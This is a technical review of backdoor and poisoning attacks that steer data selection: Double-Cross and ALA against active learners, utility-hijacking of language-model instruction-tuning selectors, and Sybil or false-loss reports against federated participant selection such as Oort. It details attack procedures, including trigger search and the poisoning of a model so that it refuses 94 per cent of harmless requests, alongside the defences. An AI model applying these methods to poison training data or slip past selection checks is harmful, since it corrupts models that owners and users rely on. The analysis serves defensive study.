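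The result is weaker evidence that individual annotators noticed nothing. *Enhanced data labeling*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how the service combines several workers' answers into one label. If three workers each independently gave the desired answer 92 per cent of the time and the service took a simple majority, about 98 per cent of images would get the desired label. Combining the answers could therefore hide occasional doubts. The form also gave workers no way to report that an image looked tampered with, and a worker who noticed the noise could still correctly answer "Rottweiler".

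Moderating ads is also harder than choosing between five very different options, such as a Rottweiler and a hummingbird. Annotators often disagree about which ads are acceptable, and visible noise might make some annotators suspicious. The opponent could reduce the disagreement by choosing very bland ads.

The SageMaker test covered selection and labelling, but nobody retrained a model on the resulting labels. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the attack would also install the backdoor on SageMaker, because the same images had done so in simulation.

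They also noticed, but did not test, a possible attack that would bypass annotators. In 2020, SageMaker labelled images automatically when the model was confident and used those labels in later retraining. An opponent could try to make the model confidently mislabel a planted image. This resembles the attack that Carlini demonstrated on semi-supervised learning, where the model also trains on its own guesses.

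### Robust training

A model that ignored faint noise would be harder to attack. Robust training tries to produce such a model by looking for the most harmful small change to each training image and then training the model to classify the changed image correctly. In symbols,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\delta$ the change and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed. In principle this should hinder a Double-Cross attack in two ways, since a faint trigger would be less able to make the model unsure and less useful to it as a clue.

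Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10. They started from a published robust model and continued robust training in every round. With the trigger at 0.75 times its generated strength, the attack success rate was 15.5 per cent after 50 rounds. At full strength it was 23.2 per cent after 20 rounds, and they expected it to rise by another 1 to 10 percentage points with more training.

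Those rates are much lower than the average of 68 per cent without the defence. Some of the difference may come from the trigger's strength, because the undefended experiments used 1.125 times the generated strength at test time. An opponent could also brighten the trigger beyond $\varepsilon$, the largest change that robust training covers. The triggers in the robust experiments were already somewhat visible, although the original object was still easy to recognise.

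This defence gives less protection the more often the opponent can try. If each ad with the trigger had an independent 15.5 per cent chance of passing the filter, an advertiser who submitted ten would get at least one through about 81 per cent of the time. The defence would help more if the owner blocked advertisers after a few rejected ads.

Robust training also makes the model less accurate on ordinary images, and few owners would accept that loss to prevent an attack that may never happen. The published CIFAR-10 model was 95 per cent accurate without robust training and 90 per cent accurate with the setting used in the test, so its error rate doubled. A stricter setting lowered accuracy to 81 per cent. The published robust ImageNet model lost at least 20 percentage points at every reported setting, so the researchers used CIFAR-10.

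### Removing anomalies without losing new data

Another possible defence is to filter out unusual images after selection and before training. But an active learner selects images because they are unusual, a problem David Miller and colleagues had already encountered with their own detector. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe this as a basic conflict between collecting novel data and keeping malicious data out.

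Suppose advertisers start using a new visual style. The classifier was not trained on it and gives those ads small margins, as it does with the planted ones. A filter that removes ads with unusually small margins would remove both, and the classifier would never learn the new style. A more lenient filter would let planted ads through.

Checking labels or accuracy doesn't solve this. The defence by Lin and colleagues starts a second round of labelling when accuracy falls. Here accuracy stays the same, and even in a second round, three more annotators would probably agree that the planted ads are harmless.

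A better filter would look for something that only planted images have, and the reuse of a single trigger may provide it. If an owner averages many selected images from one class, their differences mostly cancel out, while any pattern they all share remains. Suppose the trigger's magnitude is a tenth of a typical image's deviation from the class average. Averaging 400 planted images shrinks independent deviations by a factor of $\sqrt{400} = 20$, which leaves the trigger twice as strong as the remaining deviation.

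In practice, natural images would dilute the pattern, and photographs of the same class are not fully independent. An opponent could also split the planted images among several triggers, but each trigger would then appear in fewer images, so the model would learn it more slowly. The Double-Cross experiments did not include this kind of check.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also considered teaching annotators to recognise triggers. The pattern in one of their examples is visible when zoomed in, but an opponent can change its appearance, so it is hard to tell annotators what to look for. Owners could instead alter incoming images slightly to destroy any trigger, or test the finished model for signs of a backdoor. The researchers left these defences to future work and warned that some existing detectors might work poorly on such faint patterns.

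### Labelling services in 2026

SageMaker's labelling tool, Ground Truth, still uses the model's confidence to decide which items people label. According to AWS's *Automate data labeling*, a job begins by sending a random sample to human workers. The service trains a model on their labels and uses it to score the remaining items. It automatically labels the items with the highest confidence scores, sends low-confidence ones to people, retrains the model and repeats. For images and text, it sets the confidence threshold so that at least 95 per cent of the automatic labels should match those people would have given.

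SageMaker's automated labelling differs from the learner in the Double-Cross simulations in several ways. It isn't available for streaming jobs, where new items keep arriving, so planted images would have to be in the data set before the job started. The model also belongs to the labelling job, and an outsider normally can't query it or train a generator against it. AWS now describes retraining the model only on human labels, without the loop the researchers noticed in 2020, in which the model learned from its own labels.

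Ground Truth also continues until it has labelled the whole data set or reached a limit such as the annotation budget. If it labels the whole data set, the final data set includes every planted image, whether a person or the model labelled it. The opponent then does not need to make its images more likely to be selected, and an ordinary clean-label trigger might be enough.

An owner who wants a different model can build a custom workflow, as the researchers did. AWS's *Bring your own model for Amazon SageMaker labeling workflows with active learning* describes an example workflow that sorts news articles. The workflow automatically labels items the model is confident about and sends people a subset of the uncertain ones. The guide calls its default logic random selection, which suggests that an extremely uncertain item is no more likely to be chosen than a moderately uncertain one. In the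 example, people labelled 52 per cent of the data. Even if they had received every planted item, those items would have been over-selected by a factor of only $1/0.52$, or about 1.9.

The 2020 test can no longer be repeated with the same workforce. Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, so Ground Truth customers can no longer assign labelling jobs to its workers (*Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Ground Truth had already stopped accepting new customers on 30 July, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. Existing customers can still use their own staff or an outside labelling company.

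Mechanical Turk's workforce had also changed since the test. LeMagIT's *Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2026) cites Canadian researchers who suggested in 2025 that between 33 and 56 per cent of its accounts were puppets, extra accounts that people ran to get more work. One person might then give all three answers to a question, which would make the combined label less reliable. Many workers had also started using AI, up to 46 per cent according to a 2023 study cited in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

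AI annotators could make a Double-Cross attack either easier or harder. They might miss a faint pattern that a person would find odd. But the attack needs the planted image to be labelled correctly, and a trigger designed to confuse one model may confuse another. If the AI annotator called the Rottweiler a Dobermann, the learner would pick up a different association from the one the opponent wanted.

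Labelling work has moved to companies such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, and The Next Web reports that newer firms offer carefully chosen workers and expert annotation. The SageMaker results don't show whether such annotators would be more likely to report a trigger, since the 2020 workers weren't told to look for one.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a real Double-Cross attack, or any other deliberate steering of a deployed active learner's selection. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The owner might never notice a successful backdoor, because it leaves the model's ordinary accuracy unchanged and the planted images correctly labelled.

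An opponent who wants to get one racist ad past a filter can simply change that ad until the classifier accepts it, without influencing any training. A backdoor becomes worthwhile when the opponent has many ads to place and expects the filter to keep changing, because the opponent can reuse the same trigger and strengthen it with each retraining.

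## Backdoors planted while a model adapts to new data

A deployed classifier often becomes less accurate because the images it receives come to differ from its training images. A camera lens gets dirty, for instance, or users start taking pictures at night. The owner can collect new images, pay for labels on the most useful ones and retrain the model. Zhi and colleagues designed an attack called ALA for owners who use active learning at this stage. They argue that outsiders can rarely reach the original training data but are more likely to reach images that arrive later.

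Like the Double-Cross attack, ALA installs a backdoor with correctly labelled images. In Double-Cross, the opponent trains a neural network to produce a trigger that makes the classifier's prediction uncertain. In ALA, the opponent takes an existing trigger and alters the rest of the image until the prediction is uncertain.

### Searching for uncertainty

The attack goes like this:

1. The opponent runs the current model on all the incoming images and ranks them by entropy.
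2. Starting with the most uncertain, it looks at each image and keeps those of the target class until it has enough.
3. It makes 100 variants of each kept image, using ordinary changes such as noise, blur, brightness and contrast.
4. It adds the trigger to every variant and finds the one with the highest entropy.
5. It removes the trigger from that variant and uses it to make the next 100.
6. After up to 15 repetitions, it puts the best version, with its trigger, into the pool.

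Computer scientists call this kind of search a genetic algorithm, because it mutates candidates and breeds from the best. In symbols, the opponent looks for

$$\max_a \; H\big(M(T(a(x)))\big),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $a$ a combination of ordinary changes, $T$ the step that adds the trigger, $M$ the model and $H$ the entropy of its prediction. Suppose a picture of a frog has an entropy of 1.2, and the trigger lowers it to 0.7. If a slightly blurred and darkened variant reaches 1.0 with the trigger, the opponent continues from that variant.

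The opponent has to label some images itself in step 2. If ten classes are equally common, it has to look at about 1,000 images to find 100 of one class. That is as many as the owner labels in the whole experiment when the pool holds 10,000 images.

The search takes up to 1,500 model evaluations per image, or 150,000 for 100 images. An opponent can easily run that many on a copy of the model, but sending them to a public service would be conspicuous. The search uses only the model's confidence scores, so it would also work in a grey-box setting, although Zhi and colleagues assume an opponent who can see the parameters.

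### What the learner chose and what it learned

The experiments used three image datasets with ten classes each: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). In each of ten rounds, the learner labelled 1 per cent of the pool, choosing images by entropy, by margin, by least confidence or at random. Planted images made up 0.5 or 1.0 per cent of the pool. Zhi and colleagues used each class in turn as the target and averaged the results over all ten classes and three repetitions.

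They tried two published triggers, SIG and CL. SIG lays a regular ripple of light and dark stripes over the image. CL adds a small patch and also alters the image to make it harder for the model to classify.

The table shows results for an entropy learner with 1.0 per cent of the pool planted. "Taken" is the share of planted images the learner chose in the first round. The last three columns give the final attack success rate for a learner that chose at random, the entropy learner, and a control experiment that forced every planted image into the first round.

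| Data set and trigger | Taken, no search | Taken, after search | Success, random choice | Success, entropy | Success, all forced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ripple | 11.9% | 73.4% | 19.9% | 48.1% | 60.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ripple | 7.8% | 79.4% | 21.6% | 34.2% | 31.5% |
| SVHN, ripple | 43.6% | 86.1% | 84.4% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 3.0% | 73.9% | 11.5% | 33.8% | 66.6% |
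| Fashion-MNIST, patch | 0.0% | 61.2% | 13.3% | 22.4% | 47.6% |
| SVHN, patch | 0.0% | 62.3% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The first column is low partly because the learner selects so few images. It takes only the top 100 from a pool of 10,000, and the 100 most uncertain images of one class are spread over roughly the top 1,000 places. It would therefore choose about 10 per cent of them even if the trigger had no effect on uncertainty. The ripple left the figure near 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and raised it on SVHN, while the patch lowered it on all three datasets. The changes that come with the patch probably push many images well into a wrong class, so the model is confident but wrong about them. The search lifts the images far above their natural rank, so it does more than undo the trigger's effect.

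The number of planted images equals one round's labeling budget, so the second column also gives the share of first-round labels that went to planted images. On CIFAR-10 with the ripple, planted images received 73 of every 100 labels, an over-selection of 73.

All of those images belong to the target class, so if the target is "frog", at least 73 of the first 100 labels will be "frog". An even mix would have about ten. Uncertainty sampling often favours some classes, but a skew that large should make an owner suspicious. Counting labels by class is easy, though Zhi and colleagues do not mention it as a defence. An opponent could plant fewer images or spread them over several batches of new data, but this would make the attack weaker or slower.

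### Why the first round matters most

The learner took very few more planted images after the first round. On CIFAR-10 with the ripple, the share of planted images that the entropy learner had taken rose only from 73.4 to 73.6 per cent over the next nine rounds. Choosing at random among the remaining images would have added about 2.4 percentage points.

Zhi and colleagues explain that retraining moves the decision boundary, so the model is no longer uncertain about images tuned to its earlier version. That might reduce the selection of leftover planted images to the chance rate, but they were selected less often than that. The backdoor itself may explain the further drop, because learning it should make the model confident about those images.

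The SVHN results with the patch fit this explanation. The model never learned that backdoor, and the learner took another 5.0 percentage points of the planted images in later rounds, compared with about 3.4 expected by chance.

An opponent with continued access could tune new images to each new model. Without that access, the attack depends on the first selection after the images arrive, so an owner should check that selection most carefully.

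### Being chosen and teaching the backdoor

Steering raised the attack success rate by 28 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ripple trigger, 13 on Fashion-MNIST and 10 on SVHN. The choice of trigger and data set mattered more, since success still ranged from 10 to 94 per cent across them when every planted image entered training in the first round.

On SVHN, the ripple hardly needed steering. By the last round, the random learner had selected 11 per cent of the planted images, and about one label in 90 had gone to a planted image. The backdoor still worked 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent expected from a model with no backdoor.

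Zhi and colleagues conclude that the patch is ineffective in active learning. That is true on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 the patch succeeded more often than the ripple when all the images were forced in (66.6 against 60.3 per cent). Its success rate was half as high when the entropy learner chose the images. The learner still took about three quarters of them, so the missing quarter doesn't seem enough to explain the drop. The forced-in figure is the same however long the search ran, so it apparently comes from images that the search had not altered. The noise and blur added by the search may have made the patch harder to learn.

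More searching did not always help the attack either. With 0.5 per cent planted on CIFAR-10, going from 5 to 15 repetitions raised the entropy learner's share of the ripple images from 75 to 89 per cent in the first round, but the attack success rate stayed at about 44 per cent.

The backdoor did not show up in accuracy on ordinary images. In the ripple experiments with 1.0 per cent planted, the entropy learner's accuracy on the shifted images was 55.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, 53.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 61.1 on SVHN, compared with 55.0, 51.0 and 62.0 without planted images. These figures probably overstate how well the model would do on new images, because the tests used the pool, including images that the learner had trained on.

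Margin sampling performed about as well as entropy on Fashion-MNIST and slightly better on the other two datasets, and it selected only 10 to 25 per cent of the planted images in the first round. An owner could have switched from entropy to margin with little or no loss of performance. This protection might not last, because the opponent had tuned the images for entropy and could tune them for margin instead.

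### The headline figures of 94 and 43 per cent

In their introduction, Zhi and colleagues report success rates of up to 94 per cent and a 43 per cent improvement over random selection. The 94 per cent comes from SVHN with the ripple trigger and 1.0 per cent planted. Random selection already reached 84.4 per cent in that setting, so most of the success is due to the trigger and the data set.

The origin of the 43 is less clear. If it means percentage points, no single setting has a gap that wide. The largest gap is 41.5 points, on SVHN with the ripple and 0.5 per cent planted, where least confidence gave 92.6 per cent and random choice gave 51.1. Subtracting 51.1 from 94.1, the best result with twice as many planted images, gives 43.0, but that would compare two different experiments.

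The 51.1 per cent is also unusually low. Random choice ignores entropy, yet its success rate in that setting ranged from 51.1 to 74.0 per cent depending on the length of the search, and averaged about 64. Differences of a few points between settings therefore mean little. Measured against that average, the best gain on SVHN is about 29 points, close to the 28 on CIFAR-10.

### What the attack assumes

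The most restrictive assumption is that the opponent has access to the exact model. Zhi and colleagues tuned images on one model and planted them for another that had a different architecture, or the same architecture and a different random starting point. The selection rate of the planted images and the attack's success rate both fell to about the level of random choice. Standard methods for making such attacks work across models, including tuning on several models at once, did not help. Two equally accurate models can be unsure about different images.

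This suggests a defence that they did not test. The owner could train a second model from another random starting point, keep it private and use it only to score the pool. An opponent who had copied the deployed model, perhaps from a phone or a car, would be tuning images for the wrong model. The owner would need extra computation and might get slightly less useful labels, because the two models would be uncertain about slightly different images. The defence would fail if the opponent could also query the second model.

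The opponent also needs to see the new data before the learner does, because step 1 ranks the entire pool. Someone who only uploads pictures could not do that, but they might still manage a weaker attack with their own images, since the search contributes far more than the choice of starting images.

The pool was also unusual because the model was wrong about every image in it. Zhi and colleagues applied random corruptions, such as noise or blur, to each test image until the model misclassified it. In real use, a model would still classify many new images correctly and confidently. A more ordinary pool would probably make it easier for planted images to reach the top of the ranking, because fewer natural images would be uncertain. But the model might learn less from each planted image if it already classified that image correctly. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

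The abstract describes the planted images as undetectable to human annotators, but the experiments only simulated the annotator. The ripple has an amplitude of 50. If that refers to the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the light and dark stripes differ by up to 100 levels, about 40 per cent of the full range, which many people would notice. They might still label the image correctly, as real workers did in the Double-Cross test. In a pool of noisy and blurred pictures, people may also mistake the stripes for a camera fault.

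The Double-Cross and feature-collision attacks both used the acquisition function for poisoning in 2021, before ALA. Zhi and colleagues cite neither attack and call ALA the first framework to do this. ALA's new contributions are a search that works with existing triggers and a comparison of three uncertainty measures on a learner that chooses from a pool.

### Poisoning before or after selection

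An opponent who can alter images after the learner has chosen them doesn't need to influence the choice. In *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mendez (2025) compared opponents with and without this access. She trained small neural networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes). In each of 15 rounds, the learner chose the 1,500 images it was most uncertain about. She repeated each run with five random seeds.

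Of the two triggers, LIRA adds faint noise to the image and WaNet slightly warps it. In the "before" condition, 1 or 5 per cent of the whole pool carried the trigger. In the "after" condition, 1 or 5 per cent of the images the learner had just chosen carried it. The figures are final attack success rates.

| Data set and trigger | 1%, before | 1%, after | 5%, before | 5%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
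| MNIST, noise | 86.8% | 99.7% | 62.2% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, warp | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs, noise | 53.7% | 75.4% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| Traffic signs, warp | 62.8% | 86.5% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 81.5% | 87.7% | 79.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 51.0% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.2% |

Poisoning images after selection worked better than poisoning them before it in all twelve comparisons, by 16 percentage points on average. Mendez's explanation is that every image altered after selection enters training, whereas the learner may not select images altered earlier. She adds that outsiders rarely control the chosen images. The attacker is more likely to be someone who handles the data after selection, such as an outsourced labelling company.

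This explanation is incomplete, because the "after" condition did not simply add more poison. On CIFAR-10 the learner chose 22,500 of 47,400 images, about 47 per cent of the pool. If it had treated the altered images like any others, it would have chosen 47 per cent of them too, and they would have made up the same 1 or 5 per cent of its training data in both conditions. So the learner may have chosen fewer altered images than it would have by chance, or chosen them too late, but the thesis does not report how many it chose.

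Labels may also have affected the results. Mendez tested clean-label attacks in a separate experiment, so the images in this comparison apparently carried the opponent's label instead of the true one. Someone with access to the labelled data could set that label, but an honest annotator would give an image altered before selection its true label. The "before" figures may therefore overstate how well an outsider's attack would work.

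The attack was not always stealthy, because most owners would notice how much accuracy the traffic-sign model lost on clean images. It lost 16 to 32 percentage points when the poisoning came before selection and 9 to 14 when it came after, although Mendez describes the loss as low. On the other two data sets, the loss was at most about 8 points when the poisoning came before selection and about 2 when it came after.

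She also found that when she changed the labels, the trigger worked best when she added it to the images the model was most confident about. On CIFAR-10, with 5 per cent of each round's choices altered, the success rate was 90 per cent for the most confident images and 33 per cent for the least confident. A false label on a confident image contradicts what the model has learned, and the trigger is the only feature that explains the label. In a clean-label attack such as Double-Cross, by contrast, uncertain images should have more influence.

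A clean-label opponent who waits until after selection can run out of images. A batch of 1,500 traffic signs contains on average 35 of any one class, but poisoning 5 per cent of the batch would require 75. The success rate with the global warp was 44 per cent for traffic signs and 92 per cent for CIFAR-10, where a batch holds about 150 images of each class. An opponent who acts before selection can avoid this shortage by pushing extra target-class images into the batch, as in ALA. Mendez proposed designing triggers that make images more likely to be chosen, but did not try this in her "before" condition.

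### From uncertain images to useful text

Zhi and colleagues suggested three defences without testing them: training the model to be less overconfident, looking for anomalies among the chosen images, and mixing or randomising acquisition functions. They expected diversity-based selection to be open to attack too, but said the opponent would need to work with distances between images instead of uncertainty. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an attack. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) proposes a selection rule that combines both criteria. The paper acknowledges the risk of poisoning, but its experiments concern accuracy and labelling cost.

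More of the recent work concerns language models, which developers train to follow instructions using large collections of requests and answers, often bought or gathered from outside suppliers. Training on everything is expensive, so an automatic selector scores each record and keeps the best. An opponent can exploit this step in much the same way as in active learning. The setting is not active learning in the full sense, because each record already contains its answer and no annotator is involved. An opponent who supplies a record therefore writes both the request and the answer.

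Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, studied a supplier who writes many versions of each harmful record, scores them with a copy of the selector and submits the highest-scoring version that still does harm. Like the ALA opponent, the supplier has to satisfy two competing demands, because polishing a record for the selector tends to remove the harmful content. They use the term "enrichment factor" for over-selection.

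In one experiment, the attack aimed to make a model refuse harmless requests. Choosing the best-scoring versions of the poisoned records raised their over-selection from 1.21 to 6.07 under IFD, a selector that favours difficult records. After training, the model refused 94 per cent of harmless test requests, up from none. DEITA, which scores records for quality, selected slightly less than a proportional share of the poisoned records, and refusals rose to only 1 per cent.

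The ranking reversed when the harmful records contained insecure code. IFD selected none of them, while their share of DEITA's selection was 6.67 times their share of the pool. If the owner keeps 15 per cent of the pool, as Ren and colleagues do in their analysis, that is the highest possible ratio and means that DEITA took every planted record. An owner therefore can't solve the problem by finding one safe selector.

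*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that quality filters removed many openly harmful records, but that over 90 per cent of specially optimised records survived a filter that discarded 90 per cent of the data.

An owner can check a selector before training anything, by scoring known harmful records and counting how many score high enough to rank in the top 15 per cent of clean records. Ren and colleagues found that at least 59.6 per cent of harmful records did so in every vulnerable combination of selector and harm, and at most 0.8 per cent in every safe one. The check covers only the kinds of harm the owner thinks to test.

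Their defence has two parts. The first looks for suppliers whose records the selector picks more often than chance would explain. Suppose a supplier provides 100 of 10,000 records and the selector keeps 1,500. Random selection would keep about 15 of that supplier's records, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so 60 would be a clear warning. An active learner's owner could run the same test on the sources of its images. An honest supplier of unusually good data would also trigger it, so a warning is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack.

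The second part keeps only records that two dissimilar selectors both rank highly. The two parts together cut over-selection from 6.67 to zero for insecure code and from 3.59 to 0.67 for records containing false facts, with no loss of general ability. Ren and colleagues report that the defence also worked when the opponent tuned records against both selectors.

The supplier test depends on knowing who the suppliers are. If the opponent in the example split its 100 records evenly among 50 accounts, each account would supply two. By chance, the selector would select both records from about 2 per cent of honest two-record accounts, so even an opponent's account with both records selected would not stand out.

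## Fake participants in federated learning

A supplier who splits harmful records among 50 accounts is using Sybil identities, fake participants that one opponent controls. They are a particular problem in federated learning, where the training data stay on the participants' devices. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back only an update, the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to devices with more examples, and applies the result to the shared model.

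The server chooses participants instead of single examples, and their data already have labels, such as the word a person typed next. The server never sees these data, so a fake participant doesn't need any. It can send any update the opponent likes, and the opponent doesn't have to fool an annotator.

Servers usually pick participants at random. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that a server that samples a few thousand devices from hundreds of millions is unlikely to pick the same one twice. An opponent with one device may therefore get only one chance to poison the model. To take part continuously, it needs many identities or a way to make the server pick its existing ones more often.

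### How Oort scores participants

Guided participant selection means choosing the devices that should improve the model fastest. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Oort*, presented a system that does this. Oort gives participant $i$ the utility

$$\text{Util}(i) = |B_i| \sqrt{\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{k \in B_i} \text{Loss}(k)^2} \;\times\; \left(\frac{T}{t_i}\right)^{\alpha \text{ if } t_i > T,\ \text{else } 0},$$

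where $B_i$ is the set of examples on the device, $\text{Loss}(k)$ measures how wrong the model was about example $k$, $t_i$ is the time the device takes to train, and $T$ is the time the server would like a round to take. The constant $\alpha$, which was 2 in the experiments, sets the penalty for slow devices.

The reasoning resembles uncertainty sampling. A model learns little from examples it already handles well, so the server looks for devices where the model does badly. A phone holding 100 examples, each with a loss of 1, has a utility of 100. If each loss were 2, the utility would be 200, and if the phone also took twice the server's target time, the utility would drop to 50.

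In tests on images, text and speech, Lai and colleagues found that Oort reached a target accuracy 1.2 to 14.1 times faster than random selection. Other methods also favour participants with high loss. *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Cho and Wang, 2020) reported that this made training up to three times faster.

The device calculates its own loss and reports one total to the server. This protects privacy, because the total reveals little about individual examples, but it also means the server can't check the figure. A fake participant can claim 100 examples with a loss of 10 each and get a utility of 1,000 without training anything. It can also reply quickly to avoid the penalty for slowness.

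### Two hundred fakes among 10,000 participants

Suppose 10,000 participants have registered, 200 of them fake, and the server chooses 100 per round. If everyone is available and the server chooses at random, it picks two fakes on average. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the exact distribution. The chance of picking $i$ fakes is

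$$P(i) = \binom{200}{i}\binom{9800}{100-i} \Big/ \binom{10000}{100}.$$

About 13 per cent of rounds would contain no fakes, and about 5 per cent would contain five or more.

Now suppose the server has received a report from every participant, applies no safeguards and selects the 100 with the highest reported utility. If every fake reports a higher utility than any honest participant, all 100 places go to fakes. Over-selection is then 50, the highest possible value when fakes make up 2 per cent of participants.

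Random choice isn't completely neutral either, because real phones are often switched off, in use or low on battery. If honest devices are available with probability $p_H$ and fakes with probability $p_B$, Maric and Abbas calculate the expected share of fakes among the available participants as

$$\frac{200\,p_B}{200\,p_B + 9800\,p_H}.$$

If honest devices are available a tenth of the time and fakes are always available, fakes make up 200 of the 1,180 available devices, or 17 per cent. The opponent then gets about 17 of the 100 places without reporting a false loss.

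### Oort's safeguards

Lai and colleagues recognised that a participant might "report arbitrarily high training loss intentionally", and Oort limits the damage in several ways. It caps each participant's utility, for example at the 95th percentile. It chooses partly at random among the high scorers, and it reserves some places for participants it has never tried. In the experiments, these reserved places fell gradually from 90 per cent of the total to 20 per cent. Oort also stopped choosing a participant by utility after selecting it more than ten times.

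In the worked example, the cap gives the fakes the same score as the top 5 per cent. If Oort has tried nearly everyone, that group has 500 members, 200 fake and 300 honest. With 20 places reserved for untried honest devices, the fakes get about two fifths of the remaining 80, or 32. The true number would be somewhat lower, because Oort also admits participants who score slightly below the cut-off.

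| How the server chooses | Average number of fakes among the 100 | Over-selection |
|---|---|---|
| At random, everyone available | 2 | 1 |
| At random, honest devices available a tenth of the time | 17 | 8.5 |
| Highest reported utility, no safeguards | 100 | 50 |
| Reported utility, with Oort's cap and 20 exploratory places | Up to 32 | Up to 16 |

The cap works less well early in training. If Oort calculates the percentile from the participants it has tried, and more than 5 per cent of those are fake, the cap is a number the opponent made up. Oort prefers fast devices when it explores, so fakes that pose as new, fast phones could be selected early. All 200 might report within the first few rounds. They would then make up more than 5 per cent of the tried participants until Oort had tried 4,000, which would take about 100 rounds with the published settings.

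The limit on repeated selection is more effective over a long training run. If each fake is selected about ten times, 200 fakes can fill about 2,000 places. In 500 rounds of 100 participants, that is 4 per cent of all places, only twice their share of the population. But the limit applies to each identity separately, so an opponent who can register more fakes can get around it.

The opponent can also choose when to use those turns. Later honest updates can overwrite a poisoned update, whereas a planted example stays in an active learner's training set. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) found that the model's ability to recognise the attacked class recovered sharply when a round had fewer malicious participants than the one before, rising by as much as 60 per cent when there were four fewer. An opponent who registers its fakes shortly before training ends could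 therefore do more harm with the same number of turns.

### What Oort's tests covered

Lai and colleagues tested Oort with corrupted participants by changing the labels of photographs to random wrong categories. They either gave some devices only wrong labels or gave every device some wrong labels. The model has a high loss on mislabelled photographs, so Oort rated the devices holding them as useful. Oort still trained better models than random selection at every level of corruption.

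Oort still did better than random selection when random noise, with a standard deviation of up to five times the average utility, was added to the reported utilities.

Neither test is much like a Sybil attack. The wrong labels were random, so their errors would partly cancel out when the server averaged the updates, while an opponent's fakes would all push the model in the same direction. The noise was also random and favoured no particular group. The comparison was of the model's accuracy, so it doesn't show how often Oort picked the corrupted devices.

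### Attacks that gain selection

The closest published attack on participant selection is AirTrojan, which targets a different score. Lyu, Li and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2024 in *Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning Revisited*. The server it attacks communicates with phones by radio and prefers those that would give the highest total transmission rate with little interference. Each phone measures its own radio channel and reports the result unencrypted.

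The attacker listens to a victim's report and then submits a stronger version that appears to have less interference, so the server picks the attacker instead of the victim. In another version, the attacker pushes out a well-placed participant so that an accomplice takes its spot. Lyu and colleagues tested this with three kinds of poisoning attack, seven defences and three data sets.

In an online summary, Lyu and Li report that a stealthy poisoning attack succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time when the attacker had to compete honestly for selection. With AirTrojan, it succeeded about as often as when the attacker was guaranteed a place in every round. Most research on poisoning federated models assumes that guarantee, so it may overstate the danger from an opponent who can't influence selection.

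AirTrojan shows that false reports can get participants selected, but those reports are of radio measurements rather than training losses, and the attack doesn't depend on registering many identities. No published test of false loss reports against Oort, with or without Sybils, is known as of October 2026.

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes how a malicious participant can inflate the server's estimate of its contribution by sending artificial updates that appear to cover missing classes. Participants with low scores gained the most because their scores had the most room to rise. The paper is about the scores themselves, but a server that used them to choose future participants would presumably be open to the same attack.

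Some new designs still rely on the losses participants report. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server asks a group of participants for their losses and selects those with the highest. It also averages the reports to judge whether the last round damaged the model, and returns to an earlier version if the average rises too much. Suppose an opponent controls 4 of 200 participants and has them report 100 times the normal loss. The average nearly triples, so unless the server filters out extreme reports, the opponent might get its participants selected and also make the server discard good updates.

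Choosing participants by reputation would not necessarily be safer. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that attackers can send good updates until the server trusts them and then send bad ones. Its defense gives a high chance of selection only to participants with good records both overall and in their last ten turns.

A server could instead look for suspicious losses. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) reports that a participant's loss showed abrupt spikes when the participant began to lie after a warm-up period of normal behavior. But a fake participant could exaggerate its loss from the first report and then let the reported loss decline slowly, which would leave the server no honest period to compare with.

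### Attacks that profit from numbers

An opponent can also register fake participants, called Sybils, without interfering with selection. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that a few may be enough. In their experiment, ten honest participants each held the images of one handwritten digit, the Sybils held images of 1s labelled as 7s, and every participant took part in every round.

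| Sybils | 1s the model classified as 7s | Accuracy on the other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 88.8% |

The two Sybils made up only a sixth of the participants, but they outnumbered the participants whose data contradicted them by two to one, because only one honest participant had any 1s. The opponent would need far more Sybils if many participants held every class, as they probably would on a real network of phones.

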